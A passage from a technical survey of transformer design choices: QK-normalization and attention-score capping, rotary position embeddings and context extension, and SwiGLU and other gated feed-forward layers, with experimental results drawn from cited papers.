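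The method became a way to prevent instability when Djolonga and colleagues scaled up vision transformers, which process pieces of an image as tokens. At about 8 billion parameters, the loss started to rise within 2,000 steps. Attention scores had passed 50,000, and nearly all the weight in a row went to a single token. Applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys prevented the divergence and allowed a higher learning rate. Developers had previously lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0004 for larger vision transformers, but with normalized queries and keys, training remained stable at 0.001. The benefit grew with model size, probably because of the higher rate.

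Wortsman and colleagues found the same in language models. Without the normalization, the highest usable learning rate fell as models grew. Adding it let them train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. Normalizing each head separately worked better than normalizing across all heads.

Language models that normalize queries and keys now usually use RMSNorm. Before the learned scales are applied, each normalized query or key has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so no scaled attention score can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, or about 11.3 for heads of size 128. The learned scales can raise this limit, but they are the same for every token. Many of these models apply rotary embeddings afterward, which do not affect the limit because rotation preserves length.

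An earlier version of OLMo clipped the entries of queries, keys and values at 8. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) replaced the clipping with RMSNorm on queries and keys to keep large attention scores from making the loss diverge. They tested this change together with OLMo 2's output normalization, so its separate effect is unknown. *ViT-5* (2026) notes that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalize queries and keys. In the ViT-5 vision models, the normalization improved accuracy modestly and made sharp loss spikes much rarer.

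When training is stable without it, the normalization makes little difference to larger models. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained matched language models with and without it:

| Parameters | Validation loss, standard | Validation loss, normalized | Mean accuracy, standard | Mean accuracy, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 37.8% | 39.9% |
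| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 55.9% | 55.5% |

An ablation on stable runs of 760 million parameters or more would therefore show almost no efficiency gain from this component. It is useful in runs that would otherwise fail or need a lower learning rate.

Normalization also removes the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query makes attention sharper for that token, and a longer key increases the magnitude of that token's scores with every query. Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths among tokens in trained 190-million-parameter models. The standard model's loss rose by 0.188, so it had been using those lengths, while the normalized model's loss barely changed. Their alternative, QK-MAP, passes the input through sines and cosines,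 which stay bounded but still respond to its length. It had the lowest validation loss at every size, including 2.86 at 7 billion parameters. *QUEST* (2026) normalizes only the keys. This was enough to keep training stable in a vision transformer that crashed after about 20,000 steps with standard attention.

### Capping scores and clipping weights

Google's Gemma 2, which *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) notes has no query-key normalization, limits the scores themselves. As *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, soft-capping replaces each score $s$ with

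$$c \tanh(s/c)$$

with $c = 50$ in the attention layers. The final layer caps its outputs in the same way, with $c = 30$. Small scores hardly change: 10 becomes 9.9. A score of 50 becomes 38, and one of 500 becomes almost exactly 50.

Soft-capping prevents extreme scores but leaves the queries and keys free to grow. If they do, scores of 200 and 300 both end up close to 50, where they are nearly indistinguishable and the curve is so flat that it passes back almost no gradient. The softmax can also still saturate at scores below the cap. Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with query-key normalization.

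QK-clip, from Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, acts on the weights. Moonshot trained the model with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. Attention scores can grow quickly under Muon, so QK-clip checks the largest score $S$ in each head after an optimizer step. If $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 100, QK-clip would multiply both $W^Q$ and $W^K$ in an ordinary attention head by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. If $S$ were 400, this would halve both matrices and bring the score back to 100.

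The attention formula stays the same, so the finished model needs no extra step and keeps the information in query and key lengths. This suits Kimi K2 because its latent attention avoids building full keys during generation, and normalizing them would require building them. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) intervenes even earlier, using separate learning rates for different weights to limit how fast the scores can change.

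Small experiments support limiting the weights. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) trained two copies of a small GPT-2 with Muon, one with a related cap on the query and key weights. The uncapped model's gradients began to explode after about 56,000 steps, and its loss reached 5.18 by step 120,000, while the capped model's loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) directly compared clipping at a threshold of 30 with query-key normalization in low-precision training. The final losses differed by less than 0.01 in four comparisons.

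## Rotary position embeddings

GPT-3 and many other early language models marked word order with learned absolute positions. The model has a table with one learned vector for each position up to the training length $L$, and it adds the vector for position $t$ to the token at that position. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, point out that the table has no entry for position $L+1$, so the model cannot process a longer text. The model also has to learn from examples that tokens 5 and 6 are as close together as tokens 1,005 and 1,006. EleutherAI's 2021 article *Rotary Embeddings* notes that a token's absolute position often means little, because developers pack several short documents into one training passage.

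The distance between two tokens is usually what matters. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, builds this distance into attention by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to each token. Jianlin Su described the method in a blog post, *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2021), and the following month in a paper, *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021).

### Rotation in two dimensions

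Suppose queries and keys have only two entries each. Let the query $q$ be at position $m$ and the key $k$ at position $n$. Su and colleagues look for a function $f$ that adds position to a vector in such a way that the dot product depends on the positions only through their difference:

$$f(q, m)\cdot f(k, n) = g(q, k, m-n)$$

They describe each vector by its length and its angle. The simplest solution leaves the length alone and turns the vector by some angle $\varphi(m)$. Moving one position further along must then always add the same amount to the angle, or the result would depend on where in the text the move happened. So $\varphi(m) = m\theta$ for a constant $\theta$, and $f$ multiplies the vector by the rotation matrix

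$$R(m\theta) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and two rotations in a row add their angles. Therefore

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top}R(m\theta)^{\top}R(n\theta)\,k = q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

and only the distance between the tokens is left.

For example, take $\theta$ = 30 degrees, $q = (2, 0)$ and $k = (1, 1)$:

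| Query position | Key position | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | (−1.73, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2.73 |
| 105 | 103 | (0, −2) | (−0.37, −1.37) | 2.73 |
| 5 | 1 | (−1.73, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) | 0.73 |

Moving both tokens 100 positions changes both rotated vectors but not their dot product, which changes if the distance between the tokens doubles. In this example, a key two positions back scores higher than the same key at distance zero, where the dot product is 2, as it would be without rotation. This happens because the two vectors start 45 degrees apart, and the rotation cancels that angle at a distance of 1.5 positions. Training can therefore make a head favor a particular distance by adjusting the directions of its queries and keys.

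### Many frequencies and the base

A single rotating pair cannot tell a distance of 12 from a distance of zero, since 12 steps of 30 degrees make a full turn. RoPE therefore splits the $d_k$ entries of each query and key into $d_k/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. Pair $i$, counting from zero, turns by

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d_k}$$

radians per position. It completes a turn after $\lambda_i = 2\pi\, b^{2i/d_k}$ tokens, which is its wavelength. The attention score is the sum of the dot products of all the pairs, so it too depends only on distance.

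Su and colleagues set the constant $b$, called the base, to 10,000, the value in the 2017 sine and cosine formula. With heads of size 128, the wavelengths run from about six tokens to about 54,000. The fast pairs separate neighboring tokens, while the slow ones hardly rotate over a few thousand tokens, so their part of the score depends mostly on content. A larger base slows down every pair except the first.

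RoPE has no learned parameters and needs only a few multiplications and additions per entry instead of a full matrix product. It rotates the queries and keys in every layer but not the values, so it adds no position signal to the content that attention passes along.

Su and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the score that tends to fall with distance, which they consider a good fit for language. The score itself need not fall with the bound. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that some trained heads rely on slow pairs and barely favor nearby tokens, while others use fast pairs to favor them strongly.

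### The first tests

The experiments in *RoFormer* gave little reason to expect that most large models would adopt the method. A transformer using it scored 27.5 BLEU on English-German translation, against 27.3 for the 2017 transformer. In a BERT-style model, the method made the training loss fall faster, but after fine-tuning, the model beat BERT on three language-understanding tasks and lost on three others. Accuracy on sentiment classification fell from 93.5 to 90.7 percent, while a sentence-similarity score rose from 85.8 to 87.0. The score for recognizing duplicate questions rose from 71.2 to 86.4, a gain so much larger than the others that the two models probably weren't scored in the same way.

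The paper's evidence that rotary embeddings help with long texts comes from a test on matching Chinese legal cases. With inputs cut off at 512 tokens, the rotary model scored 68.29 percent and WoBERT, a similar model with absolute positions, scored 68.10 percent. With 1,024 tokens, the rotary model reached 69.79 percent, but Su and colleagues did not run the other models at that length. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why training converges faster with rotary embeddings.

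EleutherAI's replications were more convincing because they compared three position methods in GPT-style models with similar settings. The smaller models had about 125 million parameters and trained on roughly 30 billion tokens of web text. The larger ones had about 1.4 billion parameters and trained on roughly 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of mixed text.

| Position method | Validation loss, 125 million | Validation loss, 1.4 billion |
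|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5 relative bias | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

At the larger size, the rotary model converged about 30 percent faster than the one with learned positions and 10 to 20 percent faster than the one with T5's bias. The rotation added 1 to 3 percent to the running time once the software fused its steps. The larger models trained only briefly, so these results are stronger evidence that rotary embeddings speed up early training than that they produce a better final model.

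### Relative bias and ALiBi

T5's relative bias, from 2019, adds a learned number $b_{m-n}$ to each attention score and does not rotate queries or keys. Each short distance has its own number, longer distances are grouped into ranges that share one, and all distances beyond a certain point have the same number.

Press and colleagues simplified this further in ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which replaces the learned numbers with a fixed penalty:

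$$\text{score} = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} - a\,(m-n)$$

Each head has its own slope $a$. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten positions back, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the attention score, which divides that token's weight relative to the current token by about 150. The shallowest head subtracts only 0.04.

Their aim was to train on short passages, which is cheaper, and then use the model on longer ones. They put each method into the same 16-layer model, trained it on Wikipedia text and measured how far past the training length its predictions kept improving:

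| Position method | Extra tokens, trained on 512 | Extra tokens, trained on 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines | 20 | 50 |
| Rotary | 200 | 100 |
| T5 relative bias | 600 | 800 |
| ALiBi | over 11,000 | at least about 2,000 |

T5's bias did much better than rotary here, but it made training at least twice as slow on the GPUs used. In an earlier benchmark with different hardware and software, the slowdown was only 8.7 percent. ALiBi's training speed was within 1 percent of the sine and cosine model's. With 1.3 billion parameters, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens and tested on 2,048 had a perplexity 0.09 lower than a sine and cosine model trained on the full 2,048. When both were trained at the same length, they performed about equally.

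ALiBi's advantage comes partly from how Press and colleagues measured it. They cut the test text into separate chunks, and the first tokens of each chunk have almost no context. Longer chunks mean fewer such tokens, which they find accounts for most of ALiBi's lead over sinusoidal embeddings. Good perplexity on 10,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model uses text from 5,000 tokens back. At that distance, even the head with the weakest distance penalty, in a model with eight heads, subtracts about 20 from the attention score.

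On the Wikipedia text, ALiBi also beat rotary when both models were trained and tested on sequences of the same length, either 1,024 or 3,072 tokens. But that dataset had only about 100 million tokens, and ALiBi's lead over sinusoidal embeddings disappeared with more data and a larger model. EleutherAI ran its tests before ALiBi came out, so they did not compare it with rotary. Together, the two studies support rotary over learned positions and T5's bias at the training length, and ALiBi over rotary at longer lengths. They do not show whether ALiBi or rotary is better in a large model at its training length.

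### Why rotary models fail on longer texts

A model with rotary embeddings can fail on texts longer than those it was trained on, instead of just ignoring the tokens that are too far away, even though rotary scores depend only on distance. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, trained on 2,048 tokens, had a perplexity of 7.20 on books at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. It could not answer a question at position 3,000 even if the relevant passage was at position 2,900.

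For a fixed query and key, the score is a sum of waves that vary with the distance between the tokens, one for each pair of dimensions. Training constrains this sum only at the distances it covers. Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum, with LLaMA's 64 frequencies, to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but passed 8,000 outside it. A few distant tokens with scores that large can receive nearly all the softmax weight, leaving little for useful tokens nearby.

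Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, trace the problem to the slow pairs. In LLaMA, 23 of the 64 pairs have a wavelength longer than 2,048 tokens, so they never complete a turn during training. A longer text rotates them to relative angles that the model has never processed, whereas the fast pairs have been through every angle many times.

### Extending the context

Position interpolation, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To extend a model from length $L$ to $L'$, it replaces position $m$ with $mL/L'$. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and neighboring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. The rotation formula accepts fractions, and the sum of waves is smooth, so it cannot vary much between whole positions where training has kept it well behaved. A short period of fine-tuning lets the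 model adapt. These are the perplexities for LLaMA 7B on books, where interpolation used 1,000 fine-tuning steps and direct fine-tuning used 10,000:

| Method | At 2,048 tokens | At 8,192 | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Direct fine-tuning on 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.69 | |
| Interpolation to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.95 | |
| Interpolation to 32,768 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

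Interpolation slows all pairs by the same factor, including the fast ones that separate neighboring words. Peng and colleagues put its practical limit at about an eightfold extension, although the sixteenfold extension in the table still improved perplexity.

Raising the base avoids slowing the fast pairs. If $r = L'/L$ is the extension factor, the usual rule of thumb for the new base is

$$b' = b\,r^{\,d_k/(d_k-2)}$$

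This leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by a factor of exactly $r$, with the others in between. *Code Llama* (2023) describes a much larger increase in the base, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, with fine-tuning on passages of 16,384 tokens. The loss settled within a few gradient steps.

YaRN treats each pair according to how many turns it completes within the original training length. For LLaMA models, it leaves a pair alone if it makes more than 32 turns and interpolates it fully if it makes less than one. With LLaMA's 2,048 tokens, 17 pairs stay as they are, 23 slow down by the full extension factor and 24 get a mixture of the two treatments. YaRN also multiplies queries and keys by $0.1\ln r + 1$, which makes attention sharper. For a sixteenfold extension ($r = 16$), this multiplies every attention score by 1.63. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the values that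 gave the lowest perplexity in LLaMA models of four sizes.

YaRN extended Llama 2 from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens in 400 training steps, and then to 131,072 in another 200, using passages of about 64,000 tokens in both stages. The fine-tuning used less than about 0.1 percent as much data as the original training. Dynamic scaling, a related method, needs no fine-tuning. It increases the extension factor only as the text outgrows the original length, so the model handles short texts exactly as before. The KV cache must hold unrotated keys, because every new factor changes all the rotations.

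The rule for the base is only a rough guide. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) extended the context window of Llama 3, whose base is 500,000, and found that keeping this base made performance significantly worse. At 64,000 tokens the rule gives a base of 4 million, but 8 million worked better. At 512,000 tokens it gives 64 million, but 128 million and 256 million both worked better. For vision-language models, however, *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) found that the rule's moderate increase, from 1 million to 4 million for a fourfold extension, was enough.

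A model can also have low perplexity when its RoPE base is too small. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 with a context length of 32,000 tokens and different bases. Perplexity stayed low for all of them, but below a certain base the model became much worse at retrieving information from long texts. Most words are predictable from nearby text, so a model can have low perplexity without using the rest. This weakens the perplexity evidence for both interpolation and ALiBi.

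### Partial rotation and layers without position encoding

Some recent developers have gone the other way and rotate less. Many newer models alternate global attention layers, in which a token can draw on all earlier text, with layers that cover only a window of recent tokens or that summarize the past in a state of fixed size. Dawes and colleagues describe how the global layers changed. Google's Gemma models of 2024 used full rotary embeddings there. Alibaba's Qwen models of 2025 rotated only some of the entries in each head, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, uses no position encoding in its global layers at all. (Latent attention also confines rotation to a separate part of each key, for reasons to do with its compressed cache.)

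Partial rotation began as a way to save time when rotation was slow, but it no longer makes models faster, according to *Why random rotations are good for RoPE*, an article by the AI company NovelAI. A better reason to use it today is for handling long inputs, since an entry that never rotates cannot reach an unfamiliar angle and so can match content at any distance.

Removing position encoding altogether (NoPE) is riskier. A causal model without it still gets some information about position, because token 10 averages over ten tokens and token 1,000 over a thousand. But Dawes and colleagues note that in earlier studies such models did worse than rotary ones at the training length, though they sometimes handled longer texts better. In the tests in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a NoPE transformer scored close to zero on every measure. With the addition of Canon layers, which mix each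 token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, the NoPE model matched a rotary model with Canon layers and did slightly better on a test of reasoning depth.

Dawes and colleagues explain how such local mixing can supply position. Suppose a local layer simply averages the last 64 tokens. The outputs for two neighboring tokens then share 63 of their 64 terms, and outputs ten tokens apart share 54. If the tokens themselves are unrelated, the similarity between two outputs at distance $\delta$ is about

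$$1 - \frac{\delta}{64}$$

up to a distance of 64 and zero beyond it. The next global layer can use this similarity to favor recent tokens. A global layer that averages the whole text gives a much weaker signal: around token 1,000, outputs ten tokens apart share 99 percent of their terms, and the overlap grows as the text gets longer.

They tested this in language models with 120 and 350 million parameters that alternated windowed and global layers. The similarity between nearby tokens existed before training and grew during it. Smaller windows produced a stronger signal and a lower loss. Most of these models kept rotary embeddings in the windowed layers, where distances never exceed the window, so longer texts could not produce unfamiliar rotation angles. When the windowed layers had no position encoding either, training broke down with large windows.

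This explains how a model like Kimi K3 can work, but the evidence that it works better is mixed. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that combining local rotary layers with global NoPE layers improved overall long-context performance. *Shifting Mechanisms* itself finds no uniform improvement in retrieval from long texts. To find information, these models rely more on a token's meaning and less on its position, which helps in some retrieval tasks and causes failures in others.

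## SwiGLU and gated feed-forward layers

Most recent language models use SwiGLU in place of the 2017 feed-forward layer. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

### Separating the gate from the content

Without the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$, which T5 had already dropped, the 2017 layer is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1)\,W_2$$

Each column of $W_1$ produces one number, a hidden unit, to which the layer applies the maximum, also known as ReLU. The same number therefore decides whether the unit is active and how much it contributes. A gated layer computes two numbers for each unit, using two matrices:

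$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot xW_{\mathrm{up}}\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

For one hidden unit, $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ produces a number $u$, the content, and $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ produces a number $g$, which controls how much of $u$ passes. If $u = 2$, the unit's output is −0.28 when $g = -3$, zero when $g = 0$ and 5.7 when $g = 3$.

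Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in 2016 for convolutional language models. They put $g$ through the sigmoid function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, which lies between 0 and 1, so their gate passed a fraction of the content. SwiGLU's gate can also amplify the content or, when $g$ is negative, flip its sign and shrink it.

### Two thirds of the width

A gated layer has three matrices where the 2017 layer has two. If the stream is $d$ numbers wide and the hidden layer $h$, the 2017 layer has $2dh$ weights and a gated layer of width $h'$ has $3dh'$. These are equal when

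$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}\,h$$

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) used this rule to compare the two designs fairly. The base version of T5 has a stream of 768 numbers and a hidden layer of 3,072, so Shazeer gave the gated layers a hidden width of 2,048. Both versions then have 4,718,592 weights per feed-forward layer and need the same number of operations.

A gated layer needs more memory in training than the ungated layer it replaces. The software normally stores the inputs of the activation function for the backward pass, and a gated layer has two sets of them. In T5, that makes 4,096 numbers per token, a third more than in the ungated layer.

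### Shazeer's experiments

Shazeer tested five gated feed-forward designs and three ordinary ones in T5-base, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text over 524,288 steps and about 34 billion input tokens. Shazeer also trained each design four times for only 65,536 steps to measure the variation between runs. Each fully trained model was then fine-tuned once on a mixture of SQuAD, a question-answering test, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks.

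The table gives the loss on held-out text, which Shazeer calls log-perplexity, with the standard deviation across the short runs in brackets. GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The SQuAD column is the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Layer | Gated | Loss, short runs | Loss, full run | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
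|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | no | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| SiLU (Swish) | no | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 | 83.25 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | yes | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear (no gate function) | yes | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | yes | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
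| SwiGLU (SiLU gate) | yes | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | yes | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

SwiGLU and GEGLU are practically tied, since the differences between them are no larger than the noise. Both clearly beat ReLU, with log-perplexity lower by more than 0.05 in the short runs and about 0.04 in the full ones. A drop of 0.04 in log-perplexity is a 4 percent drop in perplexity.

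The ungated GELU and SiLU layers end up with a slightly worse final loss than ReLU, so the smooth functions do not improve it on their own. Most of the gain comes from the multiplication, since the bilinear layer, which multiplies $g$ by $u$ with no gate function, still achieves about two thirds of GEGLU's improvement.

The fine-tuning scores are less clear. The original T5 experiments had standard deviations between runs of 0.235 on GLUE, 0.416 on SuperGLUE and 0.343 on SQuAD. By that measure, SwiGLU's lead over ReLU is large on SuperGLUE, moderate on GLUE and within the noise on SQuAD. A different gated layer comes first on each benchmark. Shazeer's ReLU model scored 2.3 points higher on SQuAD than the original T5, which he attributes to leaving out dropout (randomly switching off units) during pretraining. No gated layer beat that ReLU model by even one point on SQuAD.

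### Adoption without an explanation

Shazeer proposed no reason for the result: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

Later benchmark tests found little or no gain. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports a comparison made for BLOOM, an open multilingual model. After 112 billion tokens of training, SwiGLU averaged 42.95 and GELU 42.79 on tasks without examples in the prompt. BLOOM's developers chose GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly, then found that the slowdown came mainly from the two-thirds rule. The rule gave a hidden width of 5,456, which is not a multiple of 32, the number of threads a GPU runs together, so part of the chip sat idle. The developers recommended SwiGLU for future models.

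*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no clear improvement from SwiGLU on such tasks, and the Falcon models omit it because of its memory use on 40-gigabyte GPUs. However, the experiments used GPT-3's training settings for every variant, and SwiGLU may need different ones.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen all adopted SwiGLU. It became standard because it lowered loss slightly but consistently across runs, even though benchmark averages barely improved and nobody had an accepted theory of why it worked. It was easy to try, since it takes a few lines of code and adds no parameters or arithmetic. SwiGLU is now a named operator in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging neural networks, according to ONNX's *SwiGLU* page.

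### Curved pieces or faster training

One explanation concerns the functions a gated layer can represent. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, considers a layer with a single input $x$ and a ReLU gate. In the 2017 layer, an active hidden unit contributes a straight line. In the gated layer it contributes the product of two lines,

$$D(Gx+a)(Ux+b) = D\big(GU\,x^2 + (Gb + Ua)\,x + ab\big)$$

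which is a parabola. The first layer therefore approximates a smooth curve with straight pieces and the second with curved ones. With $n$ units the error shrinks as $1/n^2$ for straight pieces and $1/n^3$ for parabolas, so doubling the width divides it by four or by eight. When Queiruga fitted small networks to a smooth one-dimensional function, the measured exponents for parameter count were 2.18 and 3.12.

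The advantage was less consistent on real data. The exponents were 0.25 and 0.39 on airfoil measurements with five inputs, but 0.09 for both layers on California house prices. Queiruga tested no language models and cautions that the effect may not dominate in large ones, where the functions to be learned may not be smooth.

If this were the main reason for SwiGLU's success in language models, its advantage should grow with model size. So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) found evidence against this in *Primer*. They trained language models with 23 to 385 million parameters, including a version with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and plotted loss against training compute on logarithmic axes. The lines for the different designs were roughly parallel, so the better designs saved a constant factor of compute over this range.

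Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue instead that gating speeds up training. They start with the gradient of the model's output for each training example. If $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the gradients for examples $i$ and $j$, a large value means that a step to correct one of them also changes the prediction for the other. In a wide two-layer network, gating changes this to approximately

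$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{d}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the inputs and $d$ is their length. For random inputs with entries of variance 1, the extra factor is about 1 when $i = j$ and close to zero otherwise, so examples interfere less with each other. The number of training steps needed for a given error grows with the condition number of this matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. With $n$ examples, Lyu and colleagues show that the condition number is of order $n/d$ without the gate and $n/d^2$ with it.

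They derived this for random Gaussian inputs and ReLU gates, but also measured lower condition numbers in a small vision transformer and in GPT-2 after adding gates. Their theory predicts that an ungated network learns faster at first and a gated one overtakes it later, as happened in their two-layer networks. At equal training loss, gated and ungated models had about the same gap between training and test loss, so gating does not seem to help by reducing overfitting. This result does not rule out Queiruga's explanation, because a layer that can represent more functions would also reach a lower training loss.

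Shazeer's results give the training-speed explanation some support. A lead that comes from faster learning should shrink as the slower model catches up, and SwiGLU's lead over ReLU fell from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 after 524,288. However, the lead was still far from zero at the end.

Both explanations depend more on the multiplication than on the exact shape of the gate, and Ge and colleagues found that the shape matters little. Their MemGLU replaces SiLU with a function that peaks at $g \approx 0.88$ and then falls back toward zero, so the gate closes again when $g$ is large. Over three seeds, its loss was 0.11 percent lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12 percent higher at 30 million. When they removed the positive tail from SwiGLU models after training, the loss rose by 0.40 and 0.96. The trained SwiGLU models relied on the tail, but models trained without it performed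 about as well. These models are too small to show whether the same is true at the sizes where developers use SwiGLU.

### GEGLU and squared ReLU

GEGLU matched SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests, so the choice between them may be based more on habit than on evidence. Google used GEGLU in T5 v1.1 and in Gemma models, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

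Squared ReLU goes without a gate. So and colleagues discovered it with an automated search that started from copies of the transformer, made random changes to their programs and kept those with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing time. After about 25,000 candidates, the most useful change it had found was to square the output of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1)^2\,W_2$$

Squared ReLU is closely related to gating. If the two input matrices of a ReGLU layer are identical, each unit computes $\max(0,z)\cdot z$, which equals $\max(0,z)^2$. Squared ReLU therefore also produces parabolas, but it needs only two matrices and can keep the full hidden width.

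David So and colleagues report that squared ReLU beat ReGLU and SwiGLU in language models that predict the next token. They recommended using it with a short convolution after the query, key and value projections. At 537 million parameters, their full design reached a perplexity of 12.35 after about a million steps, compared with 12.69 for a T5 with SwiGLU and RMSNorm and 13.25 for the original T5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of squaring the ReLU. In encoder-decoder models, the kind Shazeer had used, the design only matched the SwiGLU version.

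Few well-known models use squared ReLU, but NVIDIA has kept it in some of its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a 31.6-billion-parameter model that uses it in its mixture-of-experts layers.

### Clipped SwiGLU

Multiplying two projections can produce very large numbers. If $g$ and $u$ are both 100, a SwiGLU unit outputs 10,000, whereas a ReLU unit with the same input would output 100. *PowLU* (2026) attributes outliers during training to this quadratic growth and proposes a gate that grows more slowly.

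*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports the problem in a mixture-of-experts model, where the outputs of a few experts grew extremely large. These experts' gate and content projections were no larger overall than those of normal experts, which suggests that their large entries fell on the same hidden units. Limiting the size of the weights would not reliably prevent this, so the developers clipped the activations.

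OpenAI had already built clipping into its open-weight gpt-oss models. A footnote in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls their SwiGLU "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection" and gives no reason for either. The documentation of two software libraries, LLM Compressor's *gpt oss* and vLLM's *swiglu oai*, contains the details. For each hidden unit the model computes

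$$\hat g\,\sigma(1.702\,\hat g)\,(\hat u + 1), \qquad \hat g = \min(g,\,7), \quad \hat u = \min(\max(u,\,-7),\,7)$$

The factor 1.702 makes SiLU closely approximate GELU. For an input of 1, SiLU gives 0.73, GELU gives 0.84 and SiLU with this factor gives 0.85. OpenAI's layer is therefore closer to GEGLU than to SwiGLU. Because the layer adds 1 to the content, a unit with $u = 0$ still outputs its gate value, as an ordinary ungated layer would.

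Other developers have since limited the two projections in similar ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits OpenAI for the method. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* uses a variant named SiTU-GLU, which replaces the hard limits with the smooth $c\tanh(s/c)$ curve that Gemma 2 applied to attention scores. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for SiTU-GLU.

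| Model | Limit on the gate | Limit on the content | Largest possible product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | at most 7 | −7 to 7, then plus 1 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | at most 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | smooth, at most 4 | smooth, −25 to 25 | 100 |

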